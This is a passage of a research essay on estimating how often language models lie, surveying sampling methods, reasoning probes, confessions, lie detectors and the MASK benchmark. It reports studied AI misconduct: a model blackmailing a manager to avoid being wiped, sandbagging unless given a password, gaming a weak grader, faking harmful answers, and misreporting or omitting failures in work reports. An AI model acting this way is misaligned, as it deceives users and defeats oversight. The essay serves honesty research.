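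This approach extrapolates from differences between questions, so it depends on those differences being gradual. For model A, the line would correctly be flat. For model B, a sample that missed the two bad questions would contain only zeros and give no warning. The forecasts also vary with which questions are in the small set, and they assume that the larger set is of the same kind.

### Using a model that lies more often

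Importance sampling can measure the rate on a single question. A researcher samples from an altered model that misbehaves often, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose the original model gives the false "No" about the failed test 1% of the time, and an altered copy gives it 50% of the time. Each "No" from the copy counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a lapse. A hundred draws from the copy yield about 50 false answers, which add up to about one lapse per 100 draws, the original rate. The standard error is 0.1 percentage points, whereas 100 draws from the original would give about 1 point.

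The method is mainly useful for long answers, whose lapse rate can't be read directly from the scores. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested it on 313 harmful requests. They altered each model by steering, or adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, to make refusals less likely. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer draws. With 500 draws, the method could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, where plain sampling would usually have found no cases.

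Their plain sampling shows how much a short test can miss. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. They also applied importance sampling to sycophancy and to hallucination, in which a model makes things up. Both behaviors are closer to lying than complying with a harmful request is. On 20 leading questions for each behavior, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, with the greatest advantage for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

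Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. When Phi-4 was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for the worst rewording. If the same is true of lies, apparent differences between questions may partly be due to wording, and the lapse rate for one exact prompt is a poor guide to how often users will see lapses.

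Importance sampling can give an inaccurate estimate if the altered model words its lies differently from the original. Suppose the original usually hides a failure by writing "no issues found", while the altered model almost always writes "all tests passed". The researcher will then rarely see the original's most common lie, and the estimate will usually be too low.

In 2026 two researchers proposed a related method that mixes the original model with a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. At each token, they took a weighted average of the two models' logits. They measured how often each of several mixtures complied with harmful requests, then extended the trend to the unmixed original. For example, if mixtures with 50% and 75% weight on the original complied in 10% and 1% of draws, the original should comply in about 0.1%.

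There is good reason to expect such a trend when only two one-word answers are possible, because the gap between their logits changes in a straight line with the mixture and, for rare answers, the logarithm of the probability closely follows that gap. For longer answers, the researchers only observed the straight line, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere. They tested Qwen 3 4B on requests it had not complied with in 100 draws. The method was as good as plain sampling at identifying which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 draws, with up to 30 times fewer draws, and it did better than importance sampling. This test measured how well the method sorted requests into two groups, which is easier than estimating each rate precisely.

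### Other routes, and the limits of the judge

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied a simpler problem. It gave very small models random inputs at temperature 0 and estimated how often they would output a particular token. Each input either produced the token or didn't, so all the variance was between inputs, as it is for model B. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that produced the token, worked best. Another method fitted a curve to the model's internal activity or its scores and extended it into the tail. This was less accurate but still better than plain sampling, and it doesn't require finding an example of the behaviour, which could matter for a lie that appears only under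 conditions nobody has thought to test.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a technique from statistical physics. A program cuts a finished text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours unusual texts. It then corrects for the bias this rule introduces. The paper uses this method to find children's stories that are unusually hard to read. Readability changes by degrees, so the program can move towards rare texts gradually. To study lies this way, a researcher would need a graded measure, such as how misleading a report is, because a verdict of "lie" or "not a lie" has no intermediate steps.

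Most of these techniques need the model's weights or its token probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses only the model's responses. The method finds prompts that produce moderately severe behaviour, searches near them for prompts that produce worse behaviour, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. For example, four steps with a probability of one in ten each would give an estimate of one in 10,000. The paper tests the method on twelve models, including two frontier models, for excessive use of computing resources. The estimates varied substantially with both the model and the set of prompts.

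Every method needs a way to identify which answers are lies. If a judge wrongly flags one truthful answer in 200, a model with a true lapse rate of 0.01% will appear to have a rate of about 0.51%, and drawing more answers will make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could misbehave in ways the judge doesn't detect. Software can check a one-word answer about a failed test directly against the log, so such questions are the safest place to start measuring very rare lies.

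## What the model's reasoning and later behaviour show about a lapse

Counting false answers leaves out the text before and after them. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can show where a falsehood began. Most conversations also continue after the answer, and the later text shows whether the model repeats the falsehood or takes it back.

### Lapses that begin in the reasoning

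In the simplest version of the test-log example, chance affects only one word. A model that reasons first may have settled on its answer long before that word. Suppose its reasoning wrongly concludes in 1% of runs that no test failed. The model answers "No" with a probability of 99.9% after such reasoning, and only 0.01% after sound reasoning. The overall chance of a false answer is still about 1%, but about 99% of the lapses come from runs in which the reasoning had already reached the false conclusion.

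Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, describe the same problem in a simpler task, where models had to pick random numbers. A model's reasoning may already have committed it to one number, so scores read after the reasoning would reflect earlier draws. They turned reasoning off before reading the scores for this reason, but did not measure how often models commit early.

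Early commitment complicates the noise view, which compares the sampled word with the ranking of the scores. Before the reasoning began, the truth was ahead by 99 to 1. But just before the final word of most lapsing runs, "No" ranks first, so by Shkolnikov's standard the model prefers the falsehood. Defending the noise view would require finding an earlier word where the sampler didn't pick the top-ranked option, and showing that the false conclusion followed from it.

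Researchers disagree about how soon a model settles on an answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, such as a search function. Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on two sets of tasks. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random run with a tool call above a random run without one, and guessing gives 0.5.

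That result suggests a standing tendency, as we would expect if the disposition view were right. It does not show that a lapse is decided in advance, because the model's activity before the first token is the same in every run on a given input, whether or not that run ends in a lapse.

Esakkiraja and colleagues also pushed the models' internal activity towards or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, the push reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the tasks and the direction of the push. In their reasoning, the models often justified the new decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music. The altered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100, and its reasoning contained no sign of the push.

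*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that may decline to act, found by contrast that probes could not predict the decision well until the end of the reasoning. Probes applied a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, hardly better than a prediction from the text alone, while probes applied at the end reached 0.976. If decisions form that late, a random draw well into the reasoning could still change the answer.

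A probe may also detect the answer a model is about to write rather than the one it will settle on. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and probed it just before its reasoning first named a wrong one. One probe, fitted to the answer the model was about to name, was right 97% of the time, against 23% for guessing. A second probe, fitted to the model's final answer, was right 22% of the time, against 19% for guessing. In another test, with a different model and kind of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the one about to be named, and the researchers could not identify why. So a probe that finds "No" halfway through reasoning about a test log may show only that the model is about to write "No", perhaps to reject it.

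### Rerunning a model from inside its reasoning

A more direct method is to cut the reasoning off partway, let the model continue from there many times, and count the outcomes. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this with four open-weight reasoning models in a well-known blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. Company emails reveal that a manager called Kyle is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 pm. For each model, they collected 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and reran the model 100 times from each sentence, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95.

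The researchers labelled each sentence by its function, such as planning or self-preservation, and measured two things. The first, resilience, is the number of times they had to intervene before an idea stayed out of the reasoning. After a sentence is deleted, the model often writes something similar a few lines later, so deleting it once can make it look less important than it is. The researchers therefore found the closest match to the deleted sentence in the new text, reran the model from there, and repeated this until nothing similar enough came back.

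The second measure, importance, compares outcomes with and without the idea:

importance(S) = Σ_a p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)]

Here a is an outcome, such as explicit blackmail, a veiled threat or acceptance of the shutdown. The probability of a is q(a) when sentence S is present, and p(a) in runs where nothing like S appears from that point on. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

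Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four interventions. Their importance, measured as KL divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were equally likely, a divergence of 0.002 (with natural logarithms) would correspond to a shift of about three percentage points in the probability of blackmail. Planning sentences, such as a decision to email Kyle about the affair, had more effect.

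The planning result is not very surprising, since a plan to blackmail someone is already close to the act. The self-preservation result is more useful, but removing the sentence does not remove the emails that announce the wipe, so a wish to avoid the wipe could influence the model without appearing in the text. Macar and colleagues call this result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive evidence about the model's motives. Blackmail also differs from lying, and they chose only runs that ended in blackmail.

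A motive stated in one reasoning text is weak evidence of why a lapse occurred. Suppose a model writes that the user will be disappointed by a failed test, and then denies the failure. To find out whether that sentence mattered, a researcher can rerun the model from just before it and keep the runs in which nothing similar appears. If the denial is as common in those runs as in runs with the sentence, the sentence did not cause it.

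This result fits both the character view and the disposition view. On the character view, we would expect a threatened AI in a story to talk about survival, whether or not that talk affects what happens next. On the disposition view, leverage over Kyle might trigger the tendency to blackmail without any stated wish to survive. The result gives little support to the noise view, because the effect of planning sentences shows that the outcome depends on the content of the reasoning. Chance still helps determine which plan the model writes down.

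A second experiment in the same paper suggests that some wrong answers develop gradually rather than at a single turning point. The researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and had the model continue from longer and longer pieces of the original reasoning. The wrong answer usually became steadily more likely, as each additional part of the reasoning added a little more bias. The word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, was 30% less common in reasoning written with the hint.

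Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, and point out that it may be hard to find a single lie in it. If lapses arise in this way, they are better explained by a disposition that affects many small choices than by one unlucky token. But the hint was in the input on every run and had raised the rate of the wrong answer by at least ten percentage points. No one has identified a similar influence on an ordinary lapse that occurs in 1% of runs.

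### What follows a false word

In Shkolnikov's secret-choice game, the model nearly always kept to an option once the sampler had picked it. When he asked why it had chosen that option, the model gave reasons, though it had no reason before the sampler picked it. When he had put both a choice and a reason for it into the prompt, the model gave that reason.

By the same process, the model could come to defend an accidental "No" about the failed test. If a user asks why it said "No", it may give a fluent justification that played no part in the answer. Shkolnikov warns against treating such explanations as a record of what came before. Extending his result from a game to a lie is an extrapolation, however, because nothing in the game contradicted the sampled option, whereas the log with the failed test stays in the input and continues to make a truthful answer more likely.

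An unlikely word also has a measurable effect on what follows. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared the surprise of a token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, with the entropy of the distribution it came from, which is the average surprise to expect. They added tokens of varying likelihood to a text and measured the entropy H′ of the next prediction. The results roughly followed a straight line:

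(H′ − H)/H ≈ a (S − H)/H + β

S is the surprise of the added token, H is the entropy before it, and a and β are fitted constants. A token that is more surprising than expected leaves the model less certain about what comes next. Artificially strengthening the internal pattern that tracks surprise also raised the entropy, so the pattern at least partly causes this uncertainty.

In the test-log example without reasoning, H is 0.056 and the surprise of "No" is 4.6, about eighty times as much. The straight line may not extend to a value this extreme, but it suggests that the model would be unusually uncertain after the false word and might change course. If faulty reasoning had already raised the probability of "No" to 99.9%, its surprise would be only 0.001. We can therefore use the surprise of the false word, given all the text before it, to tell a late accident from a falsehood settled earlier.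 A late accident fits the noise view best. If the falsehood was settled earlier, either a disposition or a character could have shaped the reasoning.

Most of these measurements come from short, simple prompts and from Llama 3.1 70B, which is much less capable than current models. Agents that read long files and tool outputs may behave differently.

### Disowning a word

People who make a slip of the tongue usually notice it and say they meant something else. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do something similar. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply (wrote it himself) with an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say the word or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

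He then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the forced reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it. Adding a different word's pattern, or adding the "bread" pattern after the reply, did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, not only on how odd the word looked afterwards. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect among the models tested.

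Asvin G. and Lindsey found a related mechanism in Llama. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When they replaced its stored processing of the question with its processing of a question about haggis, it reported that its own answer about another food had been prefilled. For each of the eight subjects they tried, the replacement worked at some point in the text.

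Nothing in the network records whether the sampler or an experimenter picked a word. If an experimenter writes "No" where the sampler might have drawn it, the text is the same, and so, apart from rounding, is everything the network computes from it. When the model disowns the word, this seems to support the noise view, because the model separates what it was going to say from what appeared in its reply. But it shows at most that the word was unlikely. The model would also disown a lapse it had sampled itself, and a defender of the disposition view could reply that it was disowning something it does once in a hundred times.

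The argument also explains why models kept to their sampled options in Shkolnikov's game, where any of the ten was a reasonable choice, but disowned "bread", which had nothing to do with the sentence. A false "No" is an intermediate case because it is relevant but inconsistent with the log. Lindsey's experiment doesn't settle whether a model would disown a lapse, because the forced words were random and most presumably had probabilities well below 1%.

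The ability is also unreliable. Lindsey writes that failures of introspection remain the norm. In a related test, he added a concept to the model's activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best models succeeded about 20% of the time. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another researcher replicated the detection result in an open-weight Qwen model, and that a small amount of extra training can raise detection to 95.5%.

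Wang, Mahajan and colleagues tested longer insertions in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked models harmless questions, such as whether they preferred indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted text that favoured the opposite answer. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing its own text.

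Models often returned to their usual answer without identifying the inserted text as foreign. When the researchers invented a whole earlier reply, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases. It identified the reply as foreign but still went along with it in only 4%. In further tests, a change in writing style mainly affected whether a model identified text as foreign, while a conflict with its usual preference mainly affected whether it returned to that preference. A lapse is written in the model's own style but conflicts with its usual answer. If these results carry over from preferences to facts, a model should be more likely to correct a lapse than to identify it as foreign.

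The model might also not mention the correction. When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues asked models to continue a conversation that contained a replaced reply, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 pointed out the replacement unprompted, and they rarely did. Whether a model disowns text also depends on things other than who wrote it. Some models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded, and Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful runs. In one set-up, the test software left hidden tags in the text, and Opus 4.5 cited them as a clue.

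### Confessions

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has trained models to report their own failures. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have done and whether its own answer did so. A grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps whatever reward it earned for the original answer, even if it cheated.

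The method relies on honesty being the easiest way to earn the second reward. If an honest solution to a coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, training will favour the trick. A false confession might also fool the confession grader half the time, but an honest one can point to the trick, and if the grader can verify this more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average. In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words for a grader that was bad at counting. It learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting failures in the answers, while the confessions, judged by the same weak grader, became almost 100% accurate.

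A model that misreports a failed test should be able to confess easily afterwards, because it can still check the log. But the confession would reveal little about the cause, since the model would have the same evidence against its answer whether a stray draw or a dishonest character had produced it. Barak and colleagues report that models fail to confess more often when they were genuinely confused than when they misbehaved intentionally. A missing confession may therefore mean that the model misread the log, while a full confession is consistent with either an accident or a lie.

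Confessions also depend on the wording of the question. On a test of deliberate underperformance, models appeared to confess less often after training than before. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to avoid a rule against deploying high scorers. The views of a lapse disagree about this motive. The researchers do not yet know whether a model confesses more accurately about its own text than about another model's. If it doesn't, a confession is a careful reading of the transcript and gives no special access to what produced the answer.

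### Persistence under questioning

Asking a model whether it told the truth is a simple alternative, but only moderately informative. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Claude models judged their own statements in five settings where they often lied, with an average AUROC of 0.82. A version trained to be more honest reached 0.88. One model had learned to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When the researchers let it continue the conversation, it reported an error after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones.

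Such false admissions matter a lot when lapses are rare. Suppose a model with a lapse rate of 1% admitted errors at those two rates. In 10,000 answers, it would retract 77 of the 100 false ones and 3,960 of the 9,900 true ones, so fewer than 2% of its retractions would follow a lapse. Retractions count as evidence of a lapse only if they are much more common after false answers than after true ones.

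Asking a model general questions about its honesty is less reliable. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a description of a situation and reported how they would behave. Their reports had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour and understated harmful conduct. Asking them which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation to 0.22. A model that states the right policy may still not follow it. Gu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability. Over 1,024 separate requests, it chose one server 70% of the time and two of the others almost never. A model's statement that it always reports failed tests would therefore be poor evidence of how often it lapses.

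Some models do keep up a falsehood, at least after training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained two versions of Qwen to make thirteen models with hidden behaviours. One of the thirteen treats every user as female. It uses feminine endings when translating a sentence into French. When asked directly whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, and then denies it.

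These models were trained to deny their behaviour and do so consistently, so their denials are dispositions, not lapses. They show that a model's reasoning can contain the truth while its answer contradicts it. Lie detectors have trouble with such cases: those that use internal activity or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained denials, where 0.5 is chance. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the truth.

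A lapse that wasn't trained into a model might end much sooner, because models that oversell their work don't usually cover it up, as the two researchers who trained a model on its own false conclusions had noticed. That pattern could result from chance in sampling, a weak disposition that acts anew on each answer, or a character the model stops playing when the next question comes.

None of these experiments followed a naturally sampled lie through a series of questions. For a one-word answer, a researcher could run this test by writing "No" into the model's turn, which reproduces a real lapse exactly. A hundred follow-ups would then take a hundred runs, rather than the ten thousand or so needed to get a hundred natural lapses. Reasoning models are harder to test this way because their lapses come with the reasoning that led to them. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences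 inserted into a model's reasoning usually had little effect on its decision, while sentences the model itself had produced at that point sometimes changed it completely. A researcher would therefore have to collect real reasoning that ended in a false answer.

An evaluator could first ask the model which test failed. If the model names the test, it has dropped the falsehood. If it insists that none failed, it may be playing a liar or only staying consistent with its earlier answer. Asking about something else in the log, such as whether it contains a warning, would help to show which. A model playing a habitual liar might lie about the warning too, but one that is only staying consistent would have no reason to.

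## Whether an honest character allows occasional lapses

People who call someone honest rarely mean that she has never lied. Yet one lie can damage a reputation far more than one truthful answer can improve it. In 1979 the psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer attributed this asymmetry to what people expect of honest and dishonest characters. Observers expect an honest person to tell the truth nearly always, but they also expect a dishonest person to tell the truth when lying would bring no benefit. They therefore learn more from a lie, which fits only a dishonest character, than from a truthful answer, which fits both. The asymmetry is reversed for ability. A strong chess player can blunder through carelessness, but a weak one can't play a brilliant game by trying harder, so observers learn more from a brilliant game than from a blunder.

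John Skowronski and Donal Carlston found both patterns in experiments published in 1987. In a 2018 study by Jenifer Siegel and colleagues, participants predicted how strangers would choose between earning money and sparing someone else electric shocks. Participants were less certain of their beliefs about the strangers who behaved badly, and revised those beliefs faster. A bad impression may therefore be easier to correct than the 1979 account suggests.

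Giving one lie more weight than one truthful answer needn't be a bias. Suppose that one colleague in ten is dishonest, that dishonest colleagues lie on 20% of awkward occasions, and that honest ones lie on 1%. By Bayes' rule, one lie raises the probability that a colleague is dishonest from 10% to 69%, while one truthful answer lowers it only from 10% to 8%. Even so, 31% of the colleagues who lie on a given awkward occasion would be honest ones.

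Calling the 1% liar honest makes sense if a trait is a distribution of behaviour rather than a rule without exceptions. William Fleeson proposed this in 2001, after asking people to describe their current behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks. A typical participant ranged from quiet to outgoing, but each person's average was almost perfectly stable, and so was the amount by which each person varied. On this account, an extravert can spend an evening in silence and still be an extravert. Fleeson measured broad traits such as extraversion, not honesty, but the idea easily extends to honesty, and the trait measure of Ward and colleagues applies much the same idea to models.

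In *Honesty* (2021), the philosopher Christian Miller describes the virtue, roughly, as a reliable disposition not to intentionally distort the facts as one sees them, for good motives. It covers cheating, stealing and misleading as well as lying. A reliable disposition can still fail on rare occasions, so one lie wouldn't disprove honesty. Truthful behaviour isn't enough to prove it, because motives matter too. A shopkeeper who never lies, but only because he fears inspectors, doesn't have the virtue. Miller thinks most people have neither the virtue of honesty nor the vice of dishonesty, partly because many people in experiments cheat when they can, but much less than they could.

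### Carrying the inference over to a model

How strongly one lie suggests a dishonest person depends on how the observer came across it. In the example with the colleagues, the observer heard one answer, which nobody had picked out for being false. Suppose that model P lies in one answer in 10,000 and model Q in one in 100. If a user asks a single question, a lie is a hundred times as likely from Q as from P. Now suppose that 100,000 people each ask one question of each model, and that someone posts a screenshot if any answer is a lie. P will produce about 10 lies and Q about 1,000, so a screenshot is almost certain for both; the chance that P produces no lies is about one in 22,000. The existence of a screenshot therefore barely helps distinguish P from Q. To learn anything from it, a reader has to ask how many answers people looked through.

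Bayes' rule also gave a strong result because honest and dishonest colleagues lied at very different rates. Models don't fall clearly into two such groups. The roughly thirty models that Ren and colleagues tested with their MASK benchmark lied under pressure in 13% to 63% of scenarios, with no clear gap in the middle. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest rate, but it held accurate beliefs on only 23% of the items and so had little knowledge to contradict. A lie can still change the estimate of how often a model lies, but it can't rule the model out of an honest group, because no separate one exists.

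People also discount a false statement if they think it was a slip, and a speaker's hesitation or quick correction often helps them tell. A model's one-word lapse lacks these cues, because the text is the same no matter how the word was chosen, as Shkolnikov's outside selector showed.

Someone who still distrusts a liar a week after the lie assumes that her character hasn't changed, though it may have. That assumption is safer for a model, because fixed weights with the same input and settings have the same lapse rate next week as today. However, the developer may replace the weights or the hidden instructions in the meantime without changing the product's name.

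Finally, the inference assumes that someone who lies about one thing will lie about others. The evidence for this is fairly weak even in people. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child's conduct on one test was a poor predictor of conduct on another, with an average correlation of about 0.23. Averaging many tests gives better predictions. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.23, the average of nine tests should have a correlation of about 0.73 with the average of nine similar ones. A general tendency can therefore exist even when a single act is very weak evidence of it.

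### How MASK treats repeated answers

MASK allows a similar study of models by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it believes. Each item rests on a proposition with a gap in it, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was" followed by a number. A judge model fills the gap based on what the tested model wrote under pressure, then does the same with the neutral answers, and a program compares the two results. The facts play no part in the comparison, so a model that believed the rate was 9% would count as lying if it wrote 11.4%, even though that figure is correct. Vague replies count as evasion, and leaving something out doesn't by itself count as lying.

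Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt once in the main test. They also report a stricter score, Lying@10, which counts the model as lying if any of ten answers to the same prompt is a lie. The last column below combines the two scores to estimate the average number of lies per ten answers on items where the model lied at least once.

| Model | Lied in a single run | Lied at least once in ten runs | Lies per ten runs on those items |
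|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% | 64.0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% | 7.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 46.7% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 35.8% | 3.7 |

If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same 26.6% chance of lying on every item, it would have lied at least once in ten runs on about 95% of items. It did so on only 42.1%, so its lies were concentrated on certain items. On those items it lied in about six runs out of ten, which is too often to call most of those lies lapses. Grok 2 was even more consistent. The smallest Llama model's lies are the most like lapses, perhaps because its beliefs were unstable.

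Some of the increase over ten runs may come from the judge, since each extra run gives it another chance to flag an honest answer by mistake.

Lying@10 applies the strictest everyday standard of honesty, under which a single lie counts as a failure, but the result depends on the number of runs. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of lying on each item in each run would fail about 0.1% of the items over ten runs, 63% over 10,000, and practically all of them over 100,000. Any model with some chance of lying on each item would fail this standard given enough runs. A ten-run score is a useful stress test, but the choice of ten doesn't follow from what honesty means.

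Ren and colleagues also measured something a little like Miller's motives. They asked models to choose between outcomes, some honest, such as returning a lost wallet with the cash inside, and some dishonest, such as falsifying a financial report. They then used the choices to calculate how strongly each model preferred the honest outcomes. Models with a stronger preference lied less, with a correlation of −0.52 when the analysis included items on which a model had no consistent belief. A virtuous motive would produce that pattern, but so would training a model both to pick honest options on questionnaires and to tell the truth under pressure. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a model tells the truth because it values honesty.

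### Whether lying is one trait in models

If lying were a single trait, the models that lie most on MASK should also be the most dishonest elsewhere. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues compared MASK with a different kind of dishonesty. They gave more than 80 models harmful requests and had each choose between refusing, complying, and pretending to comply by giving an answer that looked dangerous but was deliberately wrong. Many models pretended to comply rather than refuse. QwQ-32B, for example, described how to make chemicals that don't exist.

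Across the nine models with scores on both tests, the correlation between how often they faked harmful answers and how often they lied on MASK was −0.27 (p = 0.49). A correlation at least this far from zero would turn up about half the time if the two rates were unrelated. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the tests measure distinct traits, but nine models are too few to show this. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.79 to 0.48, which includes a strong negative relationship and a moderate positive one, and only a correlation beyond 0.67 in either direction would have been significant. Five of the nine models also come from the Qwen family, so the nine are not really independent cases.

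The motives differ as well. A fake recipe for a poison protects people, whereas many MASK prompts call for a falsehood that helps whoever wrote the prompt. Someone who would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding isn't especially likely to inflate an expense claim. Whether a model faked was also hard to predict from other models in its family. Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not, and in Google's Gemini family faking became more common in newer and larger models.

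The same researchers also found evidence that different kinds of dishonesty have something in common. They trained a probe on simple true facts stated by models that had been told to play either an honest or a dishonest person. They then told three models with about 32 billion parameters each to fake harmful answers, and the probe flagged more than 99% of the fakes and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers. They could also lower QwQ-32B's rate of deliberately wrong answers to mathematics problems to 5%, or raise it to 96%, by pushing its internal activity in one direction or the other along the pattern the probe had learned.

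In most of these tests the models had been told to deceive, so the probe might have detected the instruction rather than the deception. But it also separated true from false answers in a copy of QwQ-32B that had learned to deceive without being told to. So one internal pattern seems to be involved in several kinds of dishonesty. A model that often produces one kind still won't necessarily produce another often. In the same way, a person uses the same imagination to invent an alibi and to flatter a friend, but may often do one and never the other.

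Training gives a more direct test of whether the rates move together. Wang and colleagues studied Claude models in five settings where the models lied for different reasons and about different things, including facts about the world, a secret instruction and their own goals. Training on general examples of honesty, unrelated to any of the five settings, raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The gain from training would be surprising if every kind of lie were a separate habit. In one setting, however, the researchers had kept only questions that the model answered falsely, so honesty there started at zero and could only rise. Three of the five settings also used models that had been specially trained to lie, and a habit added late may be easier to remove.

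Repeated measurements of a trait should also give similar scores. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave models standard personality questionnaires in 250 different question orders. Most of the tests ran at temperature 0, so the variation came mainly from question order, not sampling. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. In tests at temperature 0.6, models gave more variable answers with reasoning than without it. The researchers suggest that a model writes a different justification on each run and therefore reaches a different answer.

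Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, whereas people are relatively stable. This contrast is weaker if traits are distributions, because Fleeson's participants also varied widely from moment to moment while their averages held steady. One of the questionnaires given to the models has 27 questions for three traits. If a trait has nine questions and the answers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A trait score can therefore be usable even when single answers vary a lot. The bigger weakness is that these questionnaires record how a model describes itself, which can be a poor guide to what it does.

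### Rates in developers' system cards

Some system cards, the long documents developers publish about a new model's tests and risks, include rates of dishonesty for particular kinds of statement. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, Fable 5 wrote dishonest code summaries in 4.6% of cases, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. These rates don't measure how often either model misleads people about medicine or history.

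Anthropic's card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports separate tests for invented facts, going along with false premises, and lying on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, describes honesty as a cluster of properties, including asserting only what one believes, expressing the right degree of uncertainty, and not creating false impressions. A model could improve on one of these and get worse on another. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often complied with system-prompt requests to assert claims it knew were false.

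OpenAI's tests concentrate on agents that report on their own work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of whether the model deceived users about coding and about a broken search tool. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when describing their work. MASK would not count such an omission as a lie, although a user who relied on the report might see little difference.

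The figure for Google is the 48.4% that Ren and colleagues measured in Gemini 2.0 Flash. They work outside the company, tested an older model, and used prompts written to create pressure. Comparing their figure with the 4.6% for code summaries therefore doesn't show that one company's models lie ten times as often as the other's.

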